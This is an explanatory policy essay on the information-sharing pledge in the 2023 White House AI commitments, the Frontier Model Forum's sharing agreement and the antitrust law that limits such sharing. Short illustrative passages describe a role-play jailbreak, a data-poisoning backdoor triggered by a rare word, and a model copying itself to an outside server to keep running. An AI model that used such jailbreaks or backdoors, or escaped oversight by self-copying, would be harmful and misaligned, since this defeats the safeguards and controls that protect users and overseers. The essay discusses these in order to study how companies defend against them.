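# Information sharing on AI risks among companies and governments under the 2023 White House commitments

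## What the companies promised in 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, which include testing models before release, protecting them from theft, and labelling AI-generated images and audio. In the second commitment, the companies pledged to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous abilities that emerge in their models, and attempts to get around safeguards.

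Eight more companies joined the commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

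Only seven companies made the commitments at first, but Tim Fist thought the agreement was meaningful because they included most of the organisations with the expertise and computers to build the most advanced AI systems of the time. Fist's comments appear in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

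The commitments carry no penalties for companies that ignore them, and the White House set up no body to check compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats the lack of monitoring as a key design flaw. Others had noticed the gap within days. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) pointed out that some commitments call for outside oversight without any detail on who would do the auditing. *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (Morar and Trivedi, 2023) called for target dates and independent audits. Fist wanted companies to have some way to prove that they had done enough, because in security work there is a large difference between meeting a requirement on paper and meeting it well.

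Lawyers disagreed about whether anyone could enforce the commitments. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes them as broadly worded and without any enforcement mechanism. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies over the promises they make to consumers, wherever they publish them. OpenAI reproduced the whole July text on its own website. Of the eight commitments, the argument fits the promise to label AI-made pictures, which is plainly made to the public, better than the promise to share information with competitors and governments. The agency would also have to show that a company had broken its promise, and Kelley Drye concedes that the wording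 leaves "wiggle room".

### What there is to share, and with whom

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Someone who paid for ChatGPT in July 2023 was probably using one, GPT-4. It has long since stopped being a frontier model because companies have released stronger ones.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to hot-wire a car, but give working instructions when the user asks for a film scene in which a thief teaches his nephew to do it.

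A *capability of concern* is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if a model can find faults in the software that runs a regional power grid, the grid's engineers can use it to fix them, but an attacker can use the same answers to cut the power. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists other examples, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced five days after the White House event.

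These terms cover most of the pledge's subjects. "Attempts to circumvent safeguards" are mainly jailbreaks, and "dangerous or emergent capabilities" are mainly capabilities of concern. "Emergent" is the usual word for abilities that appear in a model without being planned. The remaining subject, "trust and safety risks", is much vaguer. Technology companies use the phrase for all sorts of abuse of their products, from fraud to harassment, and the White House text does not define it.

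The Forum's brief, dated 12 May 2026, is more useful because it separates "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", which people often treat as one activity.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous; no particular event sets it off | After an incident that meets set criteria, within a fixed period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
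| Direction | Between all the participants | Usually one way, from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |

A single case can involve information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a company's testers find a prompt that makes its chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and no outsider has found it yet. If the company gives the prompt to its rivals so they can test it on their own chatbots, that is information sharing. Suppose instead that a stranger has already used the prompt, and the law counts this as a reportable incident. The company's notice to the authority is incident reporting. Blocking the stranger's account, fixing the safeguard and working out what the stranger obtained are incident response.

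The Forum has an interest in how these distinctions are drawn, because mandatory reporting would burden the companies that fund it. Its brief recommends defining reportable incidents narrowly and leaving near misses to voluntary channels. There are reasonable grounds for this, since a flood of minor reports can hide the serious ones, and companies will keep information from their peers if sharing it can trigger a legal duty to report. The recommendations are also the least burdensome ones for the Forum's members, but the distinction itself doesn't depend on them.

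The pledge is a commitment to share information, with no triggering event, no deadline, and no authority to notify. A company could therefore file every incident report required by law and still have told its competitors nothing.

### The pledge, clause by clause

The pledge has a title and a paragraph of four sentences, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In the title of the information-sharing commitment, the companies "work toward" information sharing among companies and governments. Most of the other titles use firmer verbs: companies "commit to" red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults), "invest in" security, and "publicly report" what their models can do. Only the title on societal risks, under which companies "prioritize" research, is comparably soft. Companies could work toward sharing for years without achieving it, and the title sets no date for sharing to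 begin.

The paragraph opens with the companies recognising the importance of information sharing, common standards and best practices. This commits them to an opinion.

The companies then "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism", which is a firm duty that a company either met or did not. The forum is meant to let companies develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The example given is the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how an organisation can identify and handle the risks of AI. A committee that met twice a year to improve a testing manual would satisfy this commitment, even if its members never mentioned an actual jailbreak. The words "or mechanism" make the commitment looser still, since a mechanism need not be an organisation.

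Information about risks first appears in the next sentence, whose subject is the forum instead of the companies. The forum "can facilitate" technical working groups and the sharing of information on advances in frontier capabilities and on emerging threats. Because "can" describes only what a forum is able or free to do, a member that doesn't use the forum for these purposes hasn't broken any promise in this sentence.

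In the last sentence, the companies promise that they "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate" in this work. The promise is strongly worded, but "as appropriate" removes most of its force because the drafters did not specify who decides what is appropriate. Presumably the companies do. Morar and Trivedi read it that way for civil society, whose part they describe as consultation at the companies' discretion. Governments are in a slightly better position because the title names them as parties to the sharing. Yet the paragraph beneath the title contains no promise to send them anything, and meetings alone would count as engagement.

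The commitment on public reporting is more specific than the one on information sharing, which makes it less convincing to attribute the latter's vagueness to the loose language of a political announcement. The companies promise to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. For information sharing, they promise to establish or join a forum or mechanism, but the text doesn't specify when they must share information or what they must share.

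We can only guess why the companies preferred "can facilitate" to "will share". One plausible reason is that the forum did not yet exist in July 2023, so it was hard to promise to use it. Another is concern about competition law. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien mention earlier worries among researchers that antitrust law might limit cooperation on safety, and suggest that the White House's endorsement could help to allay them.

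### The fact sheet

Most people who heard of the pledge in July 2023 probably learned of it from the press or from the shorter fact sheet that the White House issued the same day, not from the full text. The fact sheet is preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy in an online collection of AI governance documents. In it, the companies "commit to sharing information" with the rest of the industry and with governments, academia and civil society. The fact sheet omits the full text's qualifiers "work toward" and "as appropriate". It also lists academia and civil society among those with whom the companies will share information, while the full text commits the companies only to engaging with them.

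The fact sheet is stronger in some respects but weaker on dangerous capabilities. It refers to sharing information on "managing AI risks", and its examples are best practices, attempts to circumvent safeguards, and technical collaboration. The full pledge names dangerous capabilities in its title. Though hedged, the full text gives a company clearer encouragement to tell others if it finds that its new model is dangerously good at designing toxins.

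Early summaries of the companies' promise differed. Ee and O'Brien described it as a promise to share best practices and findings on how malicious users could get past safeguards, which is close to the fact sheet. WilmerHale summarised it as an agreement to share standards and best practices, which is close to the "forum or mechanism" sentence. Neither summary includes a promise to warn other companies about dangerous capabilities.

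Where the documents conflict, the full text is better evidence of what the companies accepted. It lists commitments "that companies are making", and OpenAI posted it on its website as its voluntary commitments, with only a link to the fact sheet. The fact sheet is the government's account of the agreement. However, the administration repeated the unqualified statement about sharing in its September fact sheet, and the companies had stood beside the president for the first announcement. They benefited from the stronger version, which is some reason to hold them to it, though a court would probably not accept that reason.

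### The July and September texts

The administration issued a revised list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, for the eight companies that joined in September 2023. The revised list kept the pledge's title and the duty to establish or join a forum. It added the words "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations" to the start of the sentence on how the forum can facilitate sharing.

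The references to law add little, because a voluntary commitment could not have released anyone from the law, and the July list already described itself as consistent with existing laws. The reference to contracts matters more, because companies negotiate their own contracts. A confidentiality clause in an agreement with a customer or an outside tester may cover exactly the facts that other developers would want to know, and under the September wording such a clause is a good reason for not sharing them. A company could sign a broad clause and later truthfully cite it as an obstacle. But the new words take little away from what anyone had promised, because the sentence they qualify only ever described the forum as "able" to facilitate sharing, and they make explicit an excuse that companies already had.

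The preamble to the September list also has a new passage on how AI actors' responsibilities differ according to their role in developing and using AI. This fits newcomers such as Salesforce and Palantir, which mostly sell software to other organisations, and Nvidia, which is best known for its chips. It isn't obvious what such companies could share with OpenAI about dangerous capabilities.

It is unclear whether the first seven companies ever adopted the September wording. The administration presented the revised list as the eight newcomers' commitments, so the original seven presumably remained on the July text. The White House said only that Apple had signed "the voluntary commitments", without specifying which version.

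### Which models, and for how long

Both lists begin by limiting their scope. The July commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text illustrates with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. In September, the White House replaced the industry frontier with each company's own best model. A new model from Cohere or Stability AI could now be covered if it was more powerful than that company's previous best, even if it was far weaker than GPT-4.

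In the CNAS commentary, Fist pointed out that the July limit excludes every system as capable as GPT-4 or less so. As worded, the limit does not apply to the pledge on information sharing, because it operates where a commitment mentions particular models and the pledge mentions none. The commitments on red-teaming, model security, vulnerability reporting, watermarking and public reporting all contain some form of the phrase "within scope", but the pledge does not.

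There is also a practical reason to think the July limit doesn't apply. If it did, the pledge would have covered no model that anyone could use on the day of the announcement, because a model had to be stronger than everything already released. But people find most of the ways around safeguards in released models. Paul Scharre, another of the CNAS commentators, noted that after Meta released Llama 2 that month, a version without the safeguards took only a day to appear online. It would be strange for a pledge to share information on "attempts to circumvent safeguards" to leave out this case. The body of the pledge does refer to "frontier AI safety" and "frontier capabilities", so its drafters clearly had the strongest models in mind. Companies should therefore discuss those models first, but they can't treat older models as outside the subject.

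The companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They have no other end date and no procedure for leaving. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and in September it described them as a bridge to government action. Morar and Trivedi warned at the time that legislation might take a long time.

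The clause is hard to apply. "Intend" is weaker than a promise. It is also unclear whether the commitments lapse together, once regulation covers the whole list, or one at a time, as laws cover each of them. If they lapse one at a time, the outcome depends on what counts as "substantially the same issues". A law that makes companies report serious incidents to a state agency does not cover the exchange of information between competitors, so it would not obviously replace the information-sharing pledge. This question has become more pressing since California and New York passed laws on frontier developers in 2025. The change of administration did not end the commitments. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on them, but according to Wang and colleagues nobody undid the commitments themselves.

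### A company that joins and shares nothing

Would a signatory have kept its promise if it joined a suitable forum in 2023, paid its dues, attended the meetings and helped write a guide to testing, but never told the other members about any jailbreak or dangerous capability?

Read literally, the pledge seems to allow a company to join a forum, develop shared standards there, and still share no information about risks. The text requires only that the forum could facilitate such sharing. Other commitments on the list have the same weakness. A year after the first announcement, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the companies' bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting faults, for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Stein-Perlman concluded that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, because the language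 was so vague that even a bounty excluding many problems with the models arguably complied.

"Work toward" is the only phrase in the pledge that is hard to interpret literally. It appears in the title, which is as much a part of the pledge as the rest. In the autumn of 2023, the company could fairly have answered that joining was itself a step toward sharing. That answer becomes less convincing if the company has taken no further step after two or three years, because it is then hard to see how it is still working toward sharing.

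An interpretation based on the commitment's purpose is stricter. Under the preamble to the July text, companies have a duty to put security first, which includes sharing standards and best practices to prevent misuse, reduce risks to society and protect national security. A forum is meant to let members learn what the others have found. If every signatory acted as this one does, they would all have joined a forum and met the firm duty, but none would have learned anything new about the others' jailbreaks. An interpretation that allows this is probably wrong. Wang and colleagues avoid it by scoring membership of a forum separately from membership of a forum that shares information about risks. All 16 signatories met the first criterion, but fewer than half met the second.

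Judging companies by the pledge's purpose also has problems, mainly that the purpose doesn't establish how much a company must share. A company that shares nothing clearly fails, but it's unclear whether one memo a year is enough, or whether a company may withhold a finding because its lawyers are nervous or because the details would help an attacker. It's also unclear what kind of sharing counts. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the pledge by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this under information sharing, where they counted only what goes beyond public disclosure. They were surely right that the pledge should add something to the separate commitment on public reporting. But a published document does reach other companies and governments, and the pledge doesn't require the information to be secret.

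These difficulties don't arise for the silent company, though, because it has shared nothing. It has done the one definite thing it promised, but it has not worked toward sharing, and anyone who relied on the fact sheet of 21 July would have good reason to feel misled.

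## How the Frontier Model Forum was set up to carry the information

How easily a company can join a forum without sharing information depends partly on the forum. The pledge let each signatory "establish or join" one, so rival companies could create a new forum together.

In July 2023, companies had few existing forums to join for sharing information on AI risks. The Partnership on AI brought companies and charities together to discuss responsible uses of the technology, and MLCommons ran benchmarks, but neither was set up for competitors to share working jailbreaks. The US Department of Commerce announced a stronger candidate, the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, on 8 February 2024. More than 200 companies joined, including OpenAI and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Major tech companies join US AI safety consortium to set standards* (2024). Mission Critical's *White House announces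 consortium dedicated to AI safety* also lists academics, government researchers and civil society groups among the participants. Members were to help develop guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, security and watermarking.

The Consortium suited much of the pledge. Government officials ran it, it worked on shared standards, and companies without a frontier model could join. But a body with 200 members is a bad place to reveal how to get past a safeguard, because the company revealing it has to trust all the others. The Consortium also depended on the administration in office, because its work supported President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded.

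The founders of a private body can choose its members, limit its subjects and write its confidentiality rules. But the body includes no one who might object if the members share very little, and governments have to be brought in separately.

Companies could use both routes, and the Forum itself joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, according to its announcement *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member*. Only six of the 16 signatories belong to the Forum. The other ten must have passed Wang and colleagues' test of forum membership through some other body, probably the Consortium in many cases.

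### The launch and the rules for joining

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In their joint press release (Anthropic, 2023), they set four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge about risks, and applications such as early cancer detection. One of their three areas of work for the coming year was to "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information on AI safety and risks among companies, governments and others. They planned to follow responsible disclosure in cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time to fix it before publishing.

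Membership was open to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety, and were willing to contribute. The release defined frontier models as those exceeding the most advanced existing models, a definition that, read literally, excluded every product the four founders were then selling.

The Forum has since adopted a more workable definition. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company applying in December 2026 therefore needs a model that outperforms those already in wide use in December 2025, and it can trail the leaders by almost a year.

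The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists further conditions. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for handling them, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. It must also support outside research, take part in the Forum's workshops, and commit money for at least three years. None of these conditions requires a company to tell other members about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability, so the company in the previous section that stayed silent could meet them all.

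Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. According to the Forum's announcement, they had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures. An executive from each company welcomed the chance to work on best practices, and Meta's Nick Clegg spoke of "identifying and sharing" them. Neither executive mentioned warning competitors about a dangerous model. The Forum then included six of the seven companies that had appeared with the president in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, is not a member.

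### Who pays and who decides

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, and is funded by its members' fees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts its operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which works out at half a million dollars per member in the second year. Programmes took between 55 and 61 per cent of its spending in those two years. The Forum's budget is very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a secure channel between six companies depends more on good lawyers and a few trusted staff than on a large budget.

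The AI Safety Fund is a separate $12 million programme of research grants, paid for by the Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors. The Forum took over its management in 2025, when the Meridian Institute, which had run the fund, began to close.

An executive director, Chris Meserole, leads the Forum under a board of member representatives. All six board members listed in the annual report work for fee-paying member companies, four of them in policy or global affairs. At the launch, the founders also promised to set up an advisory board within months, with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". Neither the annual report nor the Forum's account of its governance mentions such a board.

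This matters for the pledge because someone has to notice when a member stops contributing. The director presumably can, but answers to the members. An independent adviser with access to the figures could have asked about it more freely.

### Did the founders build it to keep the pledge?

The dates and wording suggest that the Forum was set up to carry the information sharing pledged at the White House. It launched five days after the White House event, and all four founders took part in both. The pledge's title and the launch release both use the phrase "information sharing among companies and governments" and the vague expression "trust and safety risks". It is unlikely that two sets of drafters chose both phrases independently.

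Yet the founders did not present the Forum as a way of keeping the White House commitments their companies had accepted the week before. Their release, including its quotes from four executives, never mentions the commitments, though it credits the American and British governments, the European Union and two international groups with useful work on guardrails.

The four companies had probably begun talking before 21 July, since rivals could hardly agree on a joint organisation, with objectives and membership rules, in the five days between the pledge and the Forum's announcement. They may have accepted a duty to "establish or join a forum" because they were about to announce one anyway. They would still have fulfilled the duty, but the firmest promise in the pledge would have required nothing new of the Forum's founders.

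In the release, the founders undertook to establish mechanisms for sharing information as part of the first year's work, whereas the pledge said only that a forum "can facilitate" sharing. The founders were vaguer than the pledge about what would be shared. Their paragraph on sharing refers to "AI safety and risks" but does not mention dangerous capabilities or attempts to get around safeguards.

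### The charge that it was a lobby

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) suggested in the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. Confino described it as a trade organisation that would help craft regulations, and grouped it with other efforts at self-regulation, including the White House agreement. The worry was that companies would write lax rules for themselves, with lawmakers' help, and that a voluntary body would replace stricter law.

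Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying, gave Confino a more patient view. He thought lawmakers would have to rely on the companies' expertise because regulators would always know less about how a model was built. Since the companies had knowledge and money and the regulators had the power to make rules, he thought policymakers were responsible for keeping the industry's influence from becoming excessive.

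At the time, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft referred Confino to the press release, and Anthropic did not respond. The release contains a partial answer. In it, the founders wrote that they wanted to support government initiatives, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju said that advanced AI "requires oversight and governance". The Forum has since answered more directly that it does not lobby, although American tax law allows a 501(c)(6) organisation to do so.

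How much the restriction on lobbying excludes depends on how lobbying is defined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* includes comments to NIST and CAISI, a submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Such public comments and testimony generally are not lobbying under US law, but they are in the broader sense Fagan used, which can cover any attempt to influence policy. The restriction binds only the Forum, so its members can still lobby under their own names.

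The objection about replacing regulation is harder to dismiss, though it doesn't apply to everything the Forum does. Even under a strict law, companies would need some way to warn each other about a new jailbreak within hours. The objection applies more strongly to the argument that no law is necessary because the Forum exists.

### Twenty months to an agreement

The Forum's founders had planned to work on information sharing during its first year. The Forum announced a sharing agreement, signed by all six members, on 28 March 2025, 20 months after its launch.

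The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives a partial explanation. For about a year, the Forum had worked with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share and to put legal protections in place. These had to address trade secrets and antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. Before that, the Forum was still being set up, and it had no executive director until 25 October 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum and its discussions partway through the legal work.

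That accounts for the delay reasonably well, although the explanation comes only from the Forum. It is less clear why the members couldn't have started with a smaller agreement covering only jailbreaks and added the rest later. In the meantime, the Forum briefed members on lessons from one another's publications and helped researchers at one company notify their counterparts elsewhere.

The agreement covers three categories of information.

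*Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Suppose a company finds web pages written so that any model trained on them will drop its safeguards when given a certain rare word. Other developers who collect data from the web would want to know about those pages before their next training run.

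*Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. For example, a company could share the network addresses that hackers used when they tried to steal its model, so that the other companies could watch for those addresses on their own systems. The definition doesn't obviously cover a gang that uses an ordinary chatbot account to write fraudulent emails, and that kind of abuse may be much more common.

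*Capabilities of concern* include helping with weapons and cyberattacks, and acting without human direction (model autonomy). A company might discover before release that its new model can copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. If it shared this finding, its competitors, who may be weeks from training a similar model, could test for the same ability.

Vulnerabilities and capabilities of concern correspond to two of the pledge's three subjects. The Forum's agreement mostly leaves out the third, trust and safety risks, because it limits sharing to serious risks to national security and public safety. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's eating disorder or makes convincing fake photographs of a candidate would normally fall outside the agreement. Companies can still share such cases elsewhere, but the main body that took on the pledge has no channel for them.

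The agreement removes several reasons for members to withhold information, but signing it does not oblige them to share any. The Forum describes the sharing as voluntary. Its list of publications includes announcements of the agreement but not the agreement itself, so outsiders can't check whether it sets any minimum. The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the material.

Only members can take part. Starting this way is defensible because a company will share more freely with five known partners than with fifty strangers. But the pledge's title named governments as well as companies, and this agreement did not provide for sharing any information with governments.

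### Plans to let others in

Almost a year later, on 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared material under the agreement. The Forum planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and to build more channels among industry, governments and others "as needed". Its plans also included tools too sensitive to publish openly and practices compatible with the reporting systems governments were setting up.

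Three months later, these were still plans. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum named the same six participants, wrote that it was working to bring in other frontier companies, and said it would "explore" appropriate sharing with governments, a weaker verb than the "establish" of 2023. The Forum's list of publications, as of September 2026, shows no new participant and no government channel. A pilot may be running unannounced, since companies have reasons to keep quiet about what they exchange, but the public evidence up to December 2026 shows no result from either plan.

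In those months, the Forum also published briefs on the security of AI agents and on testing models in several languages, and in November it released a method for rating jailbreaks.

### What can go wrong

Members of sharing bodies often send too much information, a problem the rating method addresses. For example, a company might forward all 400 jailbreaks its testers collected in a month. Most of them make a chatbot swear or repeat facts from a textbook, but one reliably gets it to write working attack code. The recipients have their own lists to deal with, and they may review 300 unimportant jailbreaks before they reach the serious one. The Forum's May brief calls such material "low-value noise" and attributes it to vague mandates.

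The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out four scores for a jailbreak: how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Together the scores place the jailbreak in a tier, so that companies can fix the worst ones first. This first version covers only cyber threats. The tiers won't help much if experts at different companies routinely disagree, and the Forum has yet to establish whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

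Ratings don't help when a member never shares a jailbreak. The Forum's brief attributes under-sharing partly to poor design, where nobody is responsible for receiving a particular kind of information and acting on it. It also acknowledges that companies will withhold information if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing a competitive advantage.

The last of these is probably the hardest to solve. A company that reports a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also reveals to its rivals how good that model is. The rivals get a warning and perhaps a hint about what is coming, but the company gains nothing unless they are equally frank. In a group of six, each member can wait for the others to go first. A narrow agreement makes sharing safer but doesn't give anyone a reason to go first. Too little sharing is also much harder to detect from outside than too much, and the Forum's public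 updates give no count of what each member has contributed.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, was not among the members the Forum named in May 2026. It did not sign the White House commitments under this name or as xAI, so it has broken no promise by staying out. It is unclear whether it ever asked to join. Its absence still weakens the arrangement, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and an attacker blocked by one company can try another.

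Smaller developers may not qualify for the Forum, however willing they are to share. Cohere and Stability AI accepted the pledge in September 2023, but a company can't meet the Forum's criteria unless its best model outperforms those already in use for a year. A smaller developer may also have fewer people to find jailbreaks, which would make it one of the companies that gain most from a warning. The planned pilot starts with "other frontier AI companies", so it may not reach such a developer for some time.

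Chinese developers are absent too, and the members have used the Forum partly against them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes information exchanges meant to detect adversarial distillation, which is training a model on a competitor's outputs in violation of the competitor's terms. This is useful to the members, but it will be hard for a body that defends American companies' products to become a place where developers everywhere report dangers.

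### The other forum of July 2026

In early July 2026, news reports covered a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a different kind of frontier AI forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes an American-led international organisation in which governments and independent experts would set standards, assess capabilities and give participating countries access to the technology. Altman based the idea partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would have to create any such forum, and in late September Altman was still calling for international standards, this time before the UN Security Council.

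The large developers have made more progress with another idea from the same month. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release, funded mainly by industry. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. They are modelling the organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

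Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. No report of a launch had appeared by early December 2026, which was still within the companies' timetable.

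The criticism of 2023 has returned in a sharper form. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. His complaint has some weight because Cohere is a signatory outside the Forum, though he also has a business to protect. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, cites someone who had worked with the Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation, which may not solve the problem.

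According to the same account, the new authority would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and clarify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. That guidance could give the 2023 pledge some of the detail it lacks. But none of the reported tasks involves developers warning one another about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability, so that work would remain with the Forum and its six members.

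## What antitrust law lets competing AI companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year on legal work, partly because of antitrust law, before its members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025. No American statute prohibits an AI company from warning a rival about a jailbreak. But the main statute on agreements between competitors is a single, very general sentence, and judges have decided how it applies to information exchanges through cases about cardboard boxes, wallboard and the salaries of oil company staff.

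Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies acted together and that their joint action harmed competition unreasonably.

Courts condemn some agreements without considering any justification, because those agreements reliably do serious harm. This *per se rule* covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets. It also covers agreements to limit output, which the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), a brief in a case about turkey producers, treats as a kind of price fixing. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition in a particular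 market against the benefits to competition. If two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves to raise the price of bread, they break the law whatever their reasons. If they share a delivery van, a court would consider whether the arrangement hurt bread buyers.

Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that many different parties can bring an antitrust case. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil suits, and the Department can also prosecute. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own state's law. Customers, competitors and other private parties bring most antitrust cases, and those who win normally collect three times the damage they suffered. An AI company could therefore still be sued even if federal officials approve of safety work.

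### Boxes, wallboard and salaries

The defendants in the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) were 18 makers of cardboard boxes that accounted for about 90 per cent of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States. A company would ask a competitor what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, and the competitor usually answered, expecting the same favour in return. The companies had not agreed on what to charge, they exchanged prices irregularly, any of them could stop at will, and prices were falling.

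The Court still found a violation. The companies' understanding that each would answer the others was enough to count as acting together. The market had few large sellers, identical products and customers who chose on price, so a company that knew its competitor's price usually matched it. Three dissenting justices thought the market was too open for sharing prices to do much harm, since anyone with $50,000 to $75,000 could start a box plant, and the number of makers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years.

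The Forum calls its members' sharing voluntary, as the box makers' sharing was. Even so, a court could well find an agreement to exchange information if each member shares because it expects the others to do the same. The dispute would then be about whether the exchange harmed competition.

The US Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978) concerned wallboard makers who had checked with one another what prices they were offering. The industry was highly concentrated and its products were essentially identical, as Quimbee's *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* notes. The makers argued that they had to verify a competitor's offer before matching it under the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts charging different customers different prices but allows a seller to match a competitor's offer. The Court refused to exempt them on that ground. It also held that a criminal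 antitrust conviction requires proof of intent, and that exchanges of information are not illegal per se, because they sometimes make markets work better. Whether a given exchange is lawful depends largely on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

An engineer who tells a competitor about a jailbreak in good faith is very unlikely to face criminal charges. But a company can't assume that a good reason for talking to its competitors, even one found in another law, protects it from a civil suit.

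In the third case, Exxon and 13 other oil companies, which made up 80 to 90 per cent of their industry, pooled data on the salaries of managers and technical staff through a consulting firm, according to Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation*. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, sued, claiming that the companies were using the data to hold pay down. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, revived it in 2001. The court ruled only that Todd had alleged enough for the case to proceed, and did not decide whether the companies had done anything wrong.

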